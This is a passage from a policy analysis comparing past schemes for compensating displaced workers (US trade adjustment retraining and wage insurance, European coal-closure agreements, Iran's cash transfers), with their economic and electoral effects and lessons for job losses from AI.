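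His method has a different weakness. It measures the effect of approval only for petitions that a lenient investigator would have approved and a strict one rejected. A plant that had obviously closed because of imports would have won approval either way, so his results may not apply to the clearest victims of trade. It is also hard to believe that a vocational course produced so large a gain. Hyman cites an estimate that only 25 to 45 percent of approved workers used the programme. If all of the $50,000 average gain came from them, they would have gained an average of between $110,000 and $200,000 each over ten years, or four to seven times their annual earnings before the layoff. Hyman treats the low take-up as a sign that his figure understates the benefit of training, but something else may equally have raised approved workers' earnings, or far more of them may have taken part than the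 estimate suggests.

The programme probably did raise the earnings of people who trained and then looked for work in a normal job market. The case for paying extended benefits without training is weaker. About half of the participants in the Mathematica study took the payments but not the training, and their employment and earnings stayed below those of the comparison group throughout the four years. Participants also did worse the older they were, which is consistent with the difficulty of starting again near retirement.

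### Which retraining paid off

Hyman's finding that the gains faded is a warning to anyone who expects retraining to solve displacement by AI. He suggests that demand soon fell for the skills workers had learned. Between 2001 and 2007, the occupations workers most often trained for included computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator. By 2016 to 2018, several similar jobs, such as typist, file clerk and data-entry worker, were among the fastest-shrinking in the country, according to a 2019 report by the Century Foundation. Workers from the men's clothing trade often retrained as sewing-machine operators, in an industry that was still losing jobs to imports. In the Mathematica study, only 37 percent of trainees with a job in the fourth year worked in the occupation they had trained for.

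Longer courses may help. In states where trainees spent more weeks in training than the median, Hyman found that the gains did not fade. D'Amico and Schochet found no link between the length of training and later success. Neither comparison was designed to isolate the effect of length. A review of 97 evaluations of job training from 1995 to 2007, cited by Hyman, concluded that programmes often look ineffective at first and show benefits after a few years, which is consistent with both studies.

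Classroom training also suited many of these workers badly. Some had left school decades earlier and wanted a quick, practical way back to work, but less than 1 percent of TAA trainees learned on the job or as apprentices. Leibenluft sees more promise in sectoral training. These programmes work with local employers to prepare people for particular jobs that are hard to fill, and help them with job placement and costs such as transport. Studies have found large and lasting gains from sectoral training, but it is expensive and works only where employers are hiring, so it would be least useful if AI reduced demand for many kinds of work at once.

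Approval also made workers more mobile. In counties with high unemployment, approved workers were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. Most of the factory workers who lost jobs to Chinese imports neither moved nor changed industry. Retraining appears to have brought about some of the movement that economists had wrongly expected to happen without help.

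### Votes and requests for tariffs

Leibenluft reviews three studies of whether the aid also reduced the backlash. Yotam Margalit of Tel Aviv University studied the 2004 presidential election, using TAA applications to measure how many jobs each area had lost to trade. Voters punished the president's party more for these losses than for other job losses, especially where the government had turned down a larger share of the workers who applied.

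Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc, also political scientists, found that over 25 years, counties with a stronger record of successful TAA petitions produced fewer requests for tariffs, while failed petitions had no such effect. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that counties with higher TAA approval rates gave Donald Trump a smaller share of the vote in both the 2016 Republican primary and the general election.

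The effects were small, and Leibenluft describes those in 2016 as statistically significant but modest. The programme trained fewer than 50,000 people a year, too few to directly change many votes in an electorate of more than 120 million. Its influence must have come mostly through relatives and neighbours, or through a sense that the government was doing something. Even a small shift could matter in an election as close as that of 2016, but a county's approval rate affected only the part of its vote that depended on trade.

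Margalit's result could mean that approvals calmed people or that refusals angered them. Workers who were refused had been promised help, then learned that the government did not accept their explanation of what had happened to them. If refusals explain the result, a scheme that promises compensation for losses from AI and then rejects most claims could be worse than no scheme.

Approvals are also spread unevenly. Hyman found that investigators approved petitions from employers 22 percentage points more often than those from state job centres. People in places where employers file petitions may be less angry for other reasons, such as better severance pay. Margalit checked for one such bias and found that higher refusal rates in Democratic-leaning counties did not explain his result. The three studies agree on the direction of the effect, which makes it fairly credible, but they give little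 reason to think that a larger TAA would have prevented the tariffs that began in 2018.

### "Burial insurance"

By the 1970s, American unions were calling TAA "burial insurance", because it paid out only after workers had lost their jobs. Union members had wanted to keep those jobs, and saw a temporary payment as a poor substitute. In 1987 the weekly payment averaged about $150. D'Amico and Schochet report that workers entitled to TAA were typically older and less educated than other jobseekers and had lost relatively well-paid jobs they had held for many years, so they had little chance of finding another as good. The main union federation, the AFL-CIO, opposed the programme for a time in the 1970s as part of a wider dispute over trade. It later defended the programme, but put more effort into resisting tariff cuts. As a way to keep labour's support for free trade, the 1962 bargain had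 failed within about a decade.

Critics also argue that members of Congress who were uneasy about a trade deal could use the programme as an excuse to vote for it, without asking whether the deal should be slower or include protections. Leibenluft's example is that the United States did not use special safeguards that were available to limit surges of Chinese imports after China joined the WTO. He thinks that even a well-funded TAA would not have justified that choice.

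No one can observe whether lawmakers would have acted differently without the programme. Business groups and the leaders of both parties strongly supported trade deals, and many members would have voted for them anyway. But in 2002 Democrats made an expansion of TAA a condition of their votes to extend the president's negotiating powers, so it did help pass that measure. D'Amico and Schochet count this as a possible benefit, and calculate that if TAA contributed even modestly to passing free-trade laws, its gains would outweigh the $53,802 loss per participant. The unions object to this same effect because it also helps pass deals that put their members out of work.

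The order of events in the 1960s supports the unions. The government used its new powers under the 1962 law to complete a major round of tariff cuts with other countries in 1967, two years before it approved the first worker for help. The law did not require the aid to be working before tariffs were cut.

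## Wage insurance for older displaced workers

Retraining suited older workers least because they had few working years left to use a new skill. In 2002 Congress added a pilot scheme to Trade Adjustment Assistance that instead offered workers aged 50 and over wage insurance, a temporary payment that covers part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Few workers used the pilot, partly because they had to find a job within 26 weeks of losing the old one. Wandner (2016), in *Wage Insurance as a Policy Option in the United States*, reports that it had paid fewer than 6,800 people by 2007. A version without the deadline replaced it in 2009 and had paid more than 30,000 workers by 2021.

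The new scheme paid half the difference between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years, with no training required. Workers could receive at most $10,000 in total, and only if their new job paid $50,000 a year or less. (From 2009 to 2011 the limits were $12,000 and $55,000.) The two years began when the worker started a new job or when ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first. The state paid the worker directly, usually without the employer knowing.

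Suppose a 52-year-old who earned $50,000 takes a job at $38,000. Wage insurance pays half of the $12,000 annual gap, or $500 a month, until the worker reaches the $10,000 limit after 20 months. With these payments, the worker's income is $44,000 in the first year, $42,000 in the second and $38,000 after that. The payments replace about 42 percent of the $24,000 in wages lost over the two years. Most recipients lost less or claimed for a shorter time. The average payment was about $5,600, and 85 percent of recipients never reached the limit.

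### Workers on either side of fifty

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers on either side of the program's age limit. When a plant closes, a worker of 50 and a colleague of 49 lose their jobs for the same reason and have similar prospects, but only the older one can claim immediately. Comparing people who received wage insurance with people who did not would be misleading, because only those who found a worse-paid job could receive it. The study links trade petitions to census payroll records, as Hyman had done to study retraining, and follows 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms for up to four years after the layoff. It leaves out people who turned 50 soon after losing their jobs, since they could claim for part of the period.

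The rules for federal disability benefits also become easier to meet at 50, so some people stop looking for work. To allow for this, the researchers examined workers whose petitions the government had refused, who could not get wage insurance at any age. Two years after the layoff, refused workers just above 50 were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a job than those just below 50, while approved workers just above 50 were 8.8 points more likely to have one. The researchers attribute the whole difference between these two figures, about 16 points, to wage insurance.

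Eligibility for wage insurance raised the share of people in work by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect had faded to zero by the end of the fourth year. Over the four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more, not counting any wage insurance payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned an average of $68,630.

A large part of the $18,260 depends on the refused workers being a fair guide to the effect of disability benefits. A chart in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), a short summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows a gain of only about $10,000 among approved workers alone. The adjustment for disability benefits is still reasonable, because the disability rules loosen again at 55, when wage insurance doesn't change, and employment among approved workers then fell by about as much as it had among refused workers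 at 50.

The main results come from the half of approved petitions whose workers seemed most likely to use the scheme. The estimated gain was clearly positive whether the researchers made this selection looser or stricter, but it ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000.

### Why returning sooner raised earnings

Wage insurance makes a low-paid job more attractive. In the first year, the worker in the example would receive $44,000 from a job paying $38,000, so someone holding out for $42,000 has a reason to accept it. It also makes searching more worthwhile, because any offer below the old wage is worth more. Eligible workers spent about five quarters out of work after the layoff, one fewer than workers just under 50. Over the four years, they spent 1.26 fewer quarters without a job. Re-employed workers typically earned $8,000 to $10,000 a quarter, so the extra time in work was worth $10,000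 to $12,600. This is consistent with the researchers' estimate that about two-thirds of the gain came from working more. The rest came from higher pay among those in work, mostly in the fourth year.

The researchers found no sign that wage insurance led people into worse jobs. Starting pay, the size of the new employer and later pay growth were all about the same for eligible and ineligible workers. The researchers suggest that eligible workers were less choosy but also looked for work sooner, before a long gap made employers offer them less, and that these two effects cancelled out. In their simulation of job search, wage insurance cut time out of work, but the cut was about 40 percent smaller when offers did not worsen with waiting.

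Supporters of the scheme expected it to draw workers from declining industries into growing ones, but eligible workers were no more likely than others to change industry or move to another county. About 80 percent of workers found some job within four years, with or without wage insurance, so the scheme also did not bring back people who would otherwise never have worked again.

### How the scheme paid for itself

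Hyman and his co-authors estimate that eligibility saved the government $10,818 per worker. Slightly more than half of this was unemployment benefit that it no longer had to pay, and the rest was tax on the extra earnings. The scheme cost about $2,970 per eligible worker in payments and $149 in administration, so on these figures the government gained about $7,700. Payments were low because many eligible workers received nothing. Some had never heard of the scheme, and about a third of those who found work either earned more than before or earned too much to qualify. Even if every eligible worker had drawn the full $10,000, the savings would just have covered the cost.

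Cheaper help can also get older workers back to work sooner. *A randomized experiment on improving job search skills of older unemployed workers* (de Groot and van der Klaauw, 2026) reports on a trial with about 50,000 people in the Netherlands. A course on looking for work through friends and former colleagues raised the share who left unemployment benefits by 4.4 percentage points. It saved about €715 per participant and cost €470.

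A less obvious weakness of the American result is that the workers just under 50 also had help. They could retrain while drawing benefits for more than two years, and many probably stayed out of work to do so. Hyman's earlier study of retraining found that workers gave up income at first and gained it back later, so a four-year comparison may overstate the benefit of wage insurance. The researchers argue that this matters little because, in their simulation, cutting unemployment benefits from ten quarters to two reduced the effect of wage insurance by less than 7 percent. But the simulation leaves out anything the training added to later pay.

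An earlier study by the same team, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), suggests that the concern is justified. It compared displaced workers in Virginia aged 50 to 54 with those aged 45 to 49. The older group returned to work sooner, but after three years it earned the same share of its previous pay as the younger group, or slightly less. Most of the younger group had retrained. Earnings after a layoff fall with age anyway, so comparing such wide age bands makes wage insurance look worse than it is. Even so, the study provides no evidence that wage insurance beats retraining in the long run.

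### The trials in Canada and Germany

Canada tested a more generous scheme in 1995 and 1996. Voyer (2010), who was president of the research organisation that ran the trial, describes the results in *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project*. Researchers in five cities enrolled 8,144 people claiming unemployment benefits and offered a randomly chosen half an earnings supplement. Those who found a full-time job within 26 weeks could receive 75 percent of their lost earnings, up to 250 Canadian dollars a week, for up to two years.

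The offer raised the share who found full-time work within those six months by only 4.4 percentage points, and it did not shorten people's time on unemployment benefits. After 15 months, average earnings were 4.6 percent lower than in the comparison group, though Wandner notes that the difference was not statistically significant. Only two in ten people offered the supplement received any money. The government spent 1,340 Canadian dollars per offer and saved nothing on benefits.

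Germany ran a national scheme for workers aged 50 and over from 2003 to 2011. It covered half the loss in take-home pay in the first year and 30 percent in the second. A single person whose pay before tax fell from €4,000 to €3,500 a month lost €223 in monthly take-home pay and received €111 each month in the first year. Workers had to apply before starting the new job. Fewer than 10,000 people had taken part by 2006, and an early evaluation found no significant effect on the chance of finding work.

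To test the scheme better, van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan sent a brochure about it to 2,600 randomly chosen unemployed men in October 2011 (*Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers*, 2016). The brochure raised awareness by about 20 percentage points and increased claims among men under 60. It did not make men aged 50 to 54 more likely to find work, so the extra payments mostly went to people who would have taken the same jobs anyway. Men aged 55 to 59 who were sent the brochure were about 4 points more likely to have found a job by the end of 2012. But the scheme had closed to new claims a year earlier, so it is hard to see how the payment could have caused such a late gain. Only about 1 percent of the men in the experiment ever received the subsidy, too few to show what a widely used scheme would do.

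Hyman and his co-authors think stricter rules explain the weaker results abroad. In the revised version of their study, over 40 percent of the eligible American workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks, so the Canadian deadline would have excluded them. Six in ten of the Canadians offered the supplement did not find a job in time. The German requirement to apply in advance probably discouraged claims too.

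The deadline cannot be the whole explanation. A deadline gives people a reason to hurry, and much of the American gain came from workers who returned after only one quarter without a job, which would usually have met the Canadian deadline. The comparison groups may matter more. Americans just under 50 could stay out of work on long benefits and training, whereas the Canadian comparison group had only ordinary benefits. The American study also concentrated on the petitions whose workers were most likely to use the scheme, while the Canadian trial covered everyone who enrolled.

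Canada's trial is the cleaner test because it assigned workers at random. A government that extended wage insurance to all displaced workers should probably expect an effect closer to Canada's than to the one measured among Americans near age 50 who had lost jobs to trade. In focus groups, the Canadian workers said the offer did not make them search harder or start looking sooner, though it led them to consider lower-paid jobs and other fields. Almost all ruled out relocating.

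### When there are few jobs to take

Voyer concluded that a supplement is unlikely to succeed where even low-paid jobs are scarce, because it creates no jobs. The American evidence is somewhat more encouraging. The workers in the study lost their jobs between 2009 and 2013, when unemployment was high after the financial crisis, and the scheme worked about as well in counties with high unemployment as in others. But employers were still hiring, and fewer than 0.3 percent of people who made new unemployment claims were eligible. When so few people get an incentive to return to work, they can find jobs without noticeably affecting anyone else's chances. If millions got the same incentive while the number of jobs stayed fixed, many of them would take jobs that other unemployed people would have filled, and the government would have to pay benefits to those people instead.

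The payment also protects people least when they lose most:

| Worker who earned $50,000 | Total payment |
|---|---|
| Takes a $38,000 job at once | $10,000 |
| Takes a $38,000 job a year after the layoff | $9,000 |
| Takes a $20,000 job at once | $10,000 |
| Finds no job | Nothing |

The worker who waits a year has only 18 months of eligibility left, because the two years began when ordinary benefits ran out. The worker who falls to $20,000 reaches the payment limit after eight months and recovers a sixth of the wages lost over two years. Someone who falls from $90,000 to $55,000 gets nothing, because the new job pays too much. This rule would exclude many of the professionals whose work AI might take over.

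If AI lowered pay across a whole occupation, wage insurance would only delay the loss. The payments are designed for workers who can rebuild some of the lost pay, or adjust to living on less, within two years. In Canada, 44 percent of recipients were still drawing the supplement when it expired.

Whether the government breaks even depends on the same conditions. On the American averages, it would still do so if the gain in work and earnings were only about 29 percent of what the study found. But in a general fall in wages, more recipients would reach the payment limit. If all eligible workers did, the cost would rise from about $3,100 to about $10,150 per eligible worker, and the scheme would need almost the full gain the study found to break even. If it put nobody back to work sooner, every payment would be a net cost, as in Canada.

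The savings also depend on unemployed workers claiming benefits. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that American claims in 2026 were not rising along with unemployment. When someone without benefits finds work sooner, the government gains only the extra tax.

Employers might also offer lower wages. Suppose a worker who used to earn $50,000 is offered $38,000 instead of $40,000. With wage insurance, the worker loses only $1,000 a year from the lower offer, and the government covers the other $1,000. American employers had no reason to do this because they did not know which applicants were eligible. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary the researchers wrote for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, warns that employers might make lower offers under a larger scheme.

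A national scheme would be expensive just when governments were short of money. Wandner cites a Brookings estimate that covering all displaced workers, with payments of up to $10,000 a year, would have cost $2.6 billion in 2000 and, because of a mild recession, $5.1 billion in 2002.

### What is known about the politics

Economists first promoted wage insurance partly for political reasons. In 1986 Robert Lawrence and Robert Litan proposed it in their book *Saving Free Trade*, hoping to reduce demands for protection from imports. Robert LaLonde made a similar case for the Council on Foreign Relations in 2007. He thought fear of losing a job spread well beyond the people who lost one, so he wanted to cover every long-serving worker, whatever the cause of the layoff. He accepted that wage insurance could not guarantee support for trade. Wandner is more doubtful, because the payments are modest,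 last only a short time and reach few people.

No study appears to have measured whether wage insurance changes votes or reduces protest. Studies of how Trade Adjustment Assistance affected votes and requests for tariffs cover the whole programme, so they cannot separate the effect of the payments to older workers from the effects of retraining and extended benefits. The wage insurance scheme paid about 2,500 people a year, too few to have had much effect on elections.

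The surveys give some evidence of how recipients might feel. In the German survey, more than 70 percent of the older unemployed men thought the scheme was a suitable way to bring people like them back to work, and only about 20 percent thought claiming it carried a stigma. The Canadian workers described the supplement as a welcome cushion, but said that losing their jobs had devastated them personally as well as financially. Even with the supplement, many people who took a lower-paid job would have felt that loss and might have blamed someone for it.

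In January 2016 President Obama proposed extending wage insurance to all displaced workers who had held their jobs for at least three years. Congress did not adopt the plan.

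## Coal closures in Germany, Spain and Britain

Wage insurance helps individuals after they lose their jobs. Germany and Spain negotiated terms with unions and companies for whole coal workforces before their pits closed. Britain closed most of its mines quickly after defeating the miners' union in a strike. In all three countries the government had decided to stop supporting coal, so miners knew whom to blame.

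### Britain after the miners' strike

British miners went on strike in March 1984 over a plan to close about 20 pits, and stayed out for a year. Police made more than 11,000 arrests, and the miners went back to work without an agreement. The government then withdrew its support for the industry. *Job displacement costs of phasing out coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) reports that a third of the mines closed in 1985 and 1986. By 1994 only 26 of more than 200 were still working, and over 200,000 miners, about 90 percent of the workforce, had lost their jobs.

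The study followed 2,152 of these miners through a national earnings survey and matched each with a manual factory worker of similar age, pay and county. In the year after the job loss, miners' average earnings fell by 80 to 90 percent, counting those without work as earning nothing. Those who found jobs earned about 40 percent less than before, and about 20 percent less even after fifteen years. Over the fifteen years, miners lost an average of four to six years' pay. A similar calculation for American mass layoffs gives 1.7 years' pay over two decades.

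The upper figure is probably too high, because it counts everyone missing from the survey as having no earnings, and some had become self-employed. The lower figure leaves out miners who did not return to work within four years, so it is probably too low.

Many miners never worked again. In 1991 only about 30 percent of the people who had been miners ten years earlier had a job, and around half said they were permanently sick or had retired early. Researchers call this hidden unemployment, because people on sickness benefits do not appear in the unemployment figures. Some ex-miners were ill after years underground, but Britain was also paying for early retirement through a benefit system not designed for it.

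In the mid-1980s Britain's National Coal Board offered many miners £1,000 for each year of service, roughly two years' pay for someone who had worked for twenty. The earnings study does not count this money, but it would have covered at most half of the lost earnings. Governments also paid for retraining, help for small firms and new infrastructure in the coalfields. Rud and colleagues say these policies had limited success, and former mining communities are still among the poorest in the country.

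### Pensions for German hard-coal miners

Hard coal from Germany's deep mines also cost more than imports. On 7 February 2007 the federal government, two state governments, the mining company RAG and the miners' union IG BCE agreed to end subsidised hard-coal mining by the end of 2018, according to BMWK, the federal economics ministry. DW's *Coal Mining Deal Struck* (2007) reported that the Social Democrats had refused any layoffs, while the Christian Democrats considered the subsidies a waste of public money. Their compromise was to close the eight remaining pits gradually, as the miners reached retirement age.

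The agreement depended on long notice. Miners could draw a pension from about the age of 50, so almost anyone who was 39 or older in 2007 would qualify before the last pit closed. RAG could shrink by not replacing retirees, and younger miners could retrain. Workers also took voluntary pay cuts, according to the IEA's *Germany's closure of hard coal mines in the Ruhr and Saar regions*. Miners just below the age limit fared worse. Engineering News' *Germany's miners get shafted as coal power survives on imports* describes a 46-year-old at the last mine who narrowly missed early retirement.

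The German mines closed without large protests, but at a high price. In 2007 the industry received €2.5 billion in subsidies, or €75,000 per miner. Most of this went to covering the gap between the cost of German coal and the price of imported coal, not to compensation. The state was paying to keep unprofitable mines open until their workers were old enough to leave.

### The coal exit law of 2020

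Lignite, a soft brown coal dug from open pits, was still cheap to produce when Germany chose to give it up, mainly to cut carbon emissions. The government appointed a commission that included business associations, unions and environmental groups. Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, reports that the commission adopted its final report almost unanimously in January 2019. The law that followed in 2020 phases out coal-fired power by 2038 at the latest.

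Early estimates in WRI's *Germany's "Coal Commission"* put the total cost of the commission's proposals at €69 billion to €93 billion. Of this, €5 billion to €7 billion was for workers, including early retirement from age 58. Much more was for the lignite regions, which a companion law promised up to €40 billion by 2038 for railways, research institutes and other public investment.

Workers who lost earnings before the law passed had less protection. *Earnings lost in the green transition* (Triantafyllou, 2026) covers 2015 to 2019, when the government had begun to plan the exit and had ordered some lignite plants to close, but had not yet set up support for workers. Annual earnings in the affected industries fell by 8.6 percent relative to those of similar workers elsewhere. Nearly all of the loss fell on power-station staff rather than miners. Workers who changed employers often went to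 greener firms that paid less, and few moved to another district. The 8.6 percent is an average that includes people who kept their jobs, so it is not comparable with the British figures for miners who lost theirs.

### The Spanish agreement

Spain's coal industry employed nearly 100,000 people in the middle of the twentieth century and fewer than 1,700 by 2017, according to the appendix by Bolet, Green and González-Eguino. It survived on subsidies, which a 2010 EU decision allowed only if uncompetitive mines closed by the end of 2018. A Socialist government took office in June 2018 and proposed to negotiate the closures.

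After six weeks of talks, the Spanish government, unions and coal companies signed an agreement in October 2018 to close 28 mines by the end of 2019. Bolet, Green and González-Eguino (2023) describe the terms in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*. Miners over 48, or with 25 years' service, could retire early. Younger miners received €10,000 plus 35 days' pay for each year of service, so someone with 15 years in the mines got about 17 months' pay on top of the €10,000. They could also retrain for work in green industries. industriAll Europe's *Just Transition Agreement* (2025), a trade union federation's summary, adds that the agreement created a labour pool for former miners. Mining towns received money for new businesses and for restoring damaged land.

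The negotiators told Bolet and colleagues that the government wanted the mines closed sooner than they did, but that they respected the minister for being open about it.

| Closure | Payments to people | Payments to places |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, from 1985 | Lump sums based on service; sickness benefits | Infrastructure, help for small firms |
| German hard coal, 2007–2018 | Pensions from about 50; retraining | Long-running regional programmes |
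| German lignite, 2020–2038 | €5–7 billion, or at most €250,000–350,000 per worker | Up to €40 billion, or about €2 million per worker |
| Spain, 2019–2027 | Early pensions, redundancy pay, retraining | New businesses, land restoration |

The lignite figures per worker are based on about 20,000 jobs in lignite mines and power stations. The actual payment per person will be lower, because workers at hard-coal power stations can claim too. Spain budgeted €250 million, or about €149,000 for each of 1,677 miners and subcontractors, but that total includes the money for towns.

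### How the Spanish mining towns voted

The prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called an election for April 2019, six months after the agreement. Bolet and colleagues compared the Socialist vote in 108 mining municipalities with the vote in 416 others in the same three provinces. Mining towns had long voted more heavily for the Socialists, so they measured how much that gap changed. If the party gained 6 points in the other towns and 7.8 in mining towns, the agreement would account for the extra 1.8.

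The actual estimate was also 1.8 percentage points, with a plausible range of about half a point to three points. The estimate relies on the assumption that the gap would have stayed the same without the agreement, which is supported by how steady it had been in the four elections from 2008 to 2016. The Socialist gain was larger in towns closer to the mines. The researchers found no sign that changes in turnout or in support for the left-wing party Podemos explained the result.

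Any gain is surprising for a government that was closing the main local industry. The researchers cite a study that found governing parties lost 1.6 points in Spanish towns where a firm had moved jobs abroad. *Backlash to fossil fuel phase-outs* found that in the United States, where the government negotiated no such deal, counties that had lost coal-mining jobs moved about four points towards the Republicans in 2012.

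Most of the extra Socialist votes must have come from people who did not work in the mines. The agreement covered about 16 workers per mining town, and the average town in the study had 4,200 residents. The gain was also no larger in towns with a higher share of miners. Bolet and colleagues suggest that voters valued the investment in their towns and trusted the unions, which held local meetings to explain the agreement and publicly endorsed the Socialists before the vote. But union negotiators said they would not have been won over so easily without the payments to individuals.

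The evidence about the unions is weaker than the main result. The researchers had no union figures for individual towns, so they compared mining towns in Asturias, the most unionised of the three provinces, with those in León and Teruel. The Socialists gained more in the Asturian towns, but the comparison leaves out towns without mines, so a general swing to the party across Asturias could have produced the same result.

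The study also measured a reaction to a promise, because in April 2019 the deadline for closing the mines was still eight months away and most of the regional money had yet to arrive. The closures went ahead, and coal's share of Spanish electricity fell from 14.3 percent in 2018 to 2.8 percent in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*.

### Where compensation did not win votes

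Germany had even stronger unions and more money, but the bargain brought the government no electoral reward there. *Asymmetric backlash against structural economic change* (Stutzmann, 2025) examines towns in North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that contains the Ruhr, where a coal mine or coal power station closed between 2007 and 2022. In state elections after a closure, the Social Democrats' vote was about 1.5 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, and abstention was about 1.5 points higher. The paper's appendix shows smaller effects, of 1.0 and 1.3 points, when the 21 affected towns are compared only with similar ones. Support for the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) did not change significantly.

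Stutzmann attributes the result partly to disappointment with the Social Democrats, who had presented themselves for decades as the miners' party. Lost income seems a less likely cause, because employment and purchasing power fell only slightly after closures, and not clearly more than in similar towns. The timing may also matter, since the German study measured votes after a closure and the Spanish one measured them before. The Spanish towns might have turned against the Socialists later too.

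Lusatia is a lignite region on the Polish border in former East Germany. Clean Energy Wire, a news service on energy policy, reported that the AfD, which opposes climate policy, won decisively in the region's mining districts in the 2019 state elections in Saxony and Brandenburg. As in Spain, the voters had recently been promised money and their mines were still open, so timing cannot explain the result.

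One difference is that Spanish mines were about to lose their subsidies anyway, so the Socialists could present themselves as the party that would limit the harm. Lusatia's pits could have kept working for years, but the government chose to close them. The mayor of Spremberg, a Lusatian town, says in The Local's *Proud of our tradition* (2024) that most people there have grudgingly accepted the closure. The AfD's leading figure in the town says the closure is one of the main reasons people vote for his party, though he has an interest in saying so.

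There are also good reasons to doubt that coal explains much of the AfD's strength. The party does well across eastern Germany. In September 2026 it won 43.8 percent of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, where its voters most often named domestic security as the deciding issue, followed by immigration and social security (Clean Energy Wire, *What does the far-right state election win mean for Germany's energy transition?*). Bartl (2025), in *The Coal Phase-out in Germany and Its Regional Impact on Economic Worries*, found that between 2016 and 2021 the planned exit did not make people in lignite regions more worried about the economy.

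An older shock may matter more. After reunification in 1990, eastern lignite production fell by more than half and employment fell even faster, according to IDDRI (2018), a French policy institute. People who remembered those layoffs had reason to distrust a government that promised the next closures would be orderly. No comparison like the Spanish one separates these influences in Lusatia, so the 2019 result shows only that a large promise was not enough to prevent a far-right victory.

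Money may also be the wrong remedy for some of the anger. Political Science Now's *When the Green Transition Climate Policy Fuels Backlash* summarises research suggesting that fossil-fuel workers resent being told that their work is harmful, even when they have lost no income. A pension does not easily make up for losing an occupation that others admired. Clerical and creative workers could feel the same resentment if AI's promoters describe their work as obsolete.

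### Whether money for places calms voters

The best German evidence on place-based aid comes from outside Lusatia. Heddesheimer, Hilbig and colleagues (2026), in *Can Regional Policy Stabilize Structural Transformation?*, matched federal spending in each county with AfD results in state elections in Lower Saxony, Bavaria and Hesse in 2022 and 2023. In counties with many jobs in high-emission industries, an extra €100 per resident for infrastructure was associated with an AfD vote share about one point lower. Across all counties the effect was much smaller. The researchers' summary in Social Europe, *Targeted Infrastructure Spending Slows AfD Gains In Germany's Industrial Heartlands*, reports that infrastructure spending one standard deviation above average reduced the AfD vote by 0.23 points. Support for businesses had no clear effect, and programmes to promote democracy had none.

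Voters may respond to infrastructure because they can see it. But the estimate comes from three western states and can't simply be scaled up to predict the effect in Lusatia, whose share of the €40 billion is roughly €15,000 per resident over eighteen years, far more than in any of the counties studied. Aid for places also doesn't necessarily help the people who lost their jobs. After the surge of Chinese imports, new jobs in exposed towns went mostly to people other than the displaced factory workers. A new research institute in Lusatia may do little for a 50-year-old excavator driver, though it may persuade his neighbours that the town has a future.

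Aid can also arrive too late. Bartl notes that support for the Ruhr lagged behind the decline of its mines, which caused major political conflict, whereas the lignite regions were promised money before their pits closed. The early money still did not prevent the AfD's success. The American grants to towns hurt by trade were small and late, so they don't show what place-based aid can do.

### What AI job loss would lack

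The coal agreements won consent from the negotiating parties more reliably than from voters. Unions and companies signed in both Germany and Spain, and the closures went ahead. Germany's coal exit law is still in force. State governments cannot repeal it, but the AfD now leads some national polls and could try if it won federal power.

Job losses from AI would probably lack at least two of the four conditions that made these bargains possible. One was a known closing date, which let coal negotiators work out who would be old enough to retire. Bookkeeping will have no announced end date, and most bookkeepers will lose tasks before they lose jobs.

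The number of workers was also small. At Spain's cost per job, a similar bargain would come to about €149 billion for every million workers who lost their jobs to AI. Early retirement would suit only the older workers, and many of the people paid to stop working could still do something else.

Strong unions could speak for nearly all miners and persuade them to accept a deal. Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and clerical and professional staff seldom organise by occupation. Unions are better placed in countries where they bargain for whole industries, and might negotiate retraining and notice periods in banking or insurance before job losses begin.

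If AI raises output as much as its makers expect, a government willing to pay would be the easiest condition to meet. But Bolet and colleagues stress that the Spanish coal companies accepted the deal because they were weak and dependent on state aid. The companies that gain from AI would be among the strongest in the economy, and a government would have to tax them to pay for any similar deal.

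## Cash for everyone in Iran and Alaska

The coal agreements promised large sums to workers whom the negotiators could count. A universal cash payment gives the same sum to every resident, whether or not they lost anything. Iran introduced one in 2010 to make up for a steep rise in energy prices. Alaska has paid one every year since 1982 out of its oil wealth.

### How Iran paid people before raising prices

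For decades the Iranian government sold fuel at home for a fraction of its export price, which mostly benefited people with cars. Salehi-Isfahani (2014) estimates in *Iran’s subsidy reform from promise to disappointment* that the rich gained about 15 times as much as the poor from cheap petrol. But energy and bread took up more than 6 percent of the poorest tenth's spending and only about 2 percent of the richest tenth's, so a sudden price rise would have hurt the poor most.

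In December 2010 Iran's government raised the prices of energy and bread to between two and nine times their old level. In return it paid each registered person 455,000 rials a month, about $45. That was 28 percent of the median income per person, and a family of four received more than half the minimum wage.

*Iran–The Chronicles of the Subsidy Reform* (Guillaume, Zytek and Farzin, 2011) is an inside account of the preparations, since Farzin was the deputy minister in charge. Officials first meant to pay only poorer households, but found no reliable way to identify them. From 19 October they credited two months' payments to new bank accounts, province by province, and froze the money until prices rose. People could see the money but not spend it, so they had proof that the government would pay and a reason to want the price rise to go ahead. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced the rise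 on television three hours before it took effect. By then 61 million people, about 80 percent of the population, had money waiting, and within months the number passed 70 million. By comparison, America's Trade Adjustment Assistance probably reached fewer than a quarter of the workers who lost jobs to imports.

The government also stockpiled food, controlled other prices and let motorists buy one more month's fuel at the old price. Senior officials warned people not to protest. Salehi-Isfahani reports that the change went through without the unrest that usually follows much smaller increases. The Washington Institute, however, says that several days of protest followed, though on a much smaller scale than in 2019. Bolivia and Pakistan tried to raise energy prices within days of Iran, and public opposition forced both to retreat.

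### Whether Iranians worked less

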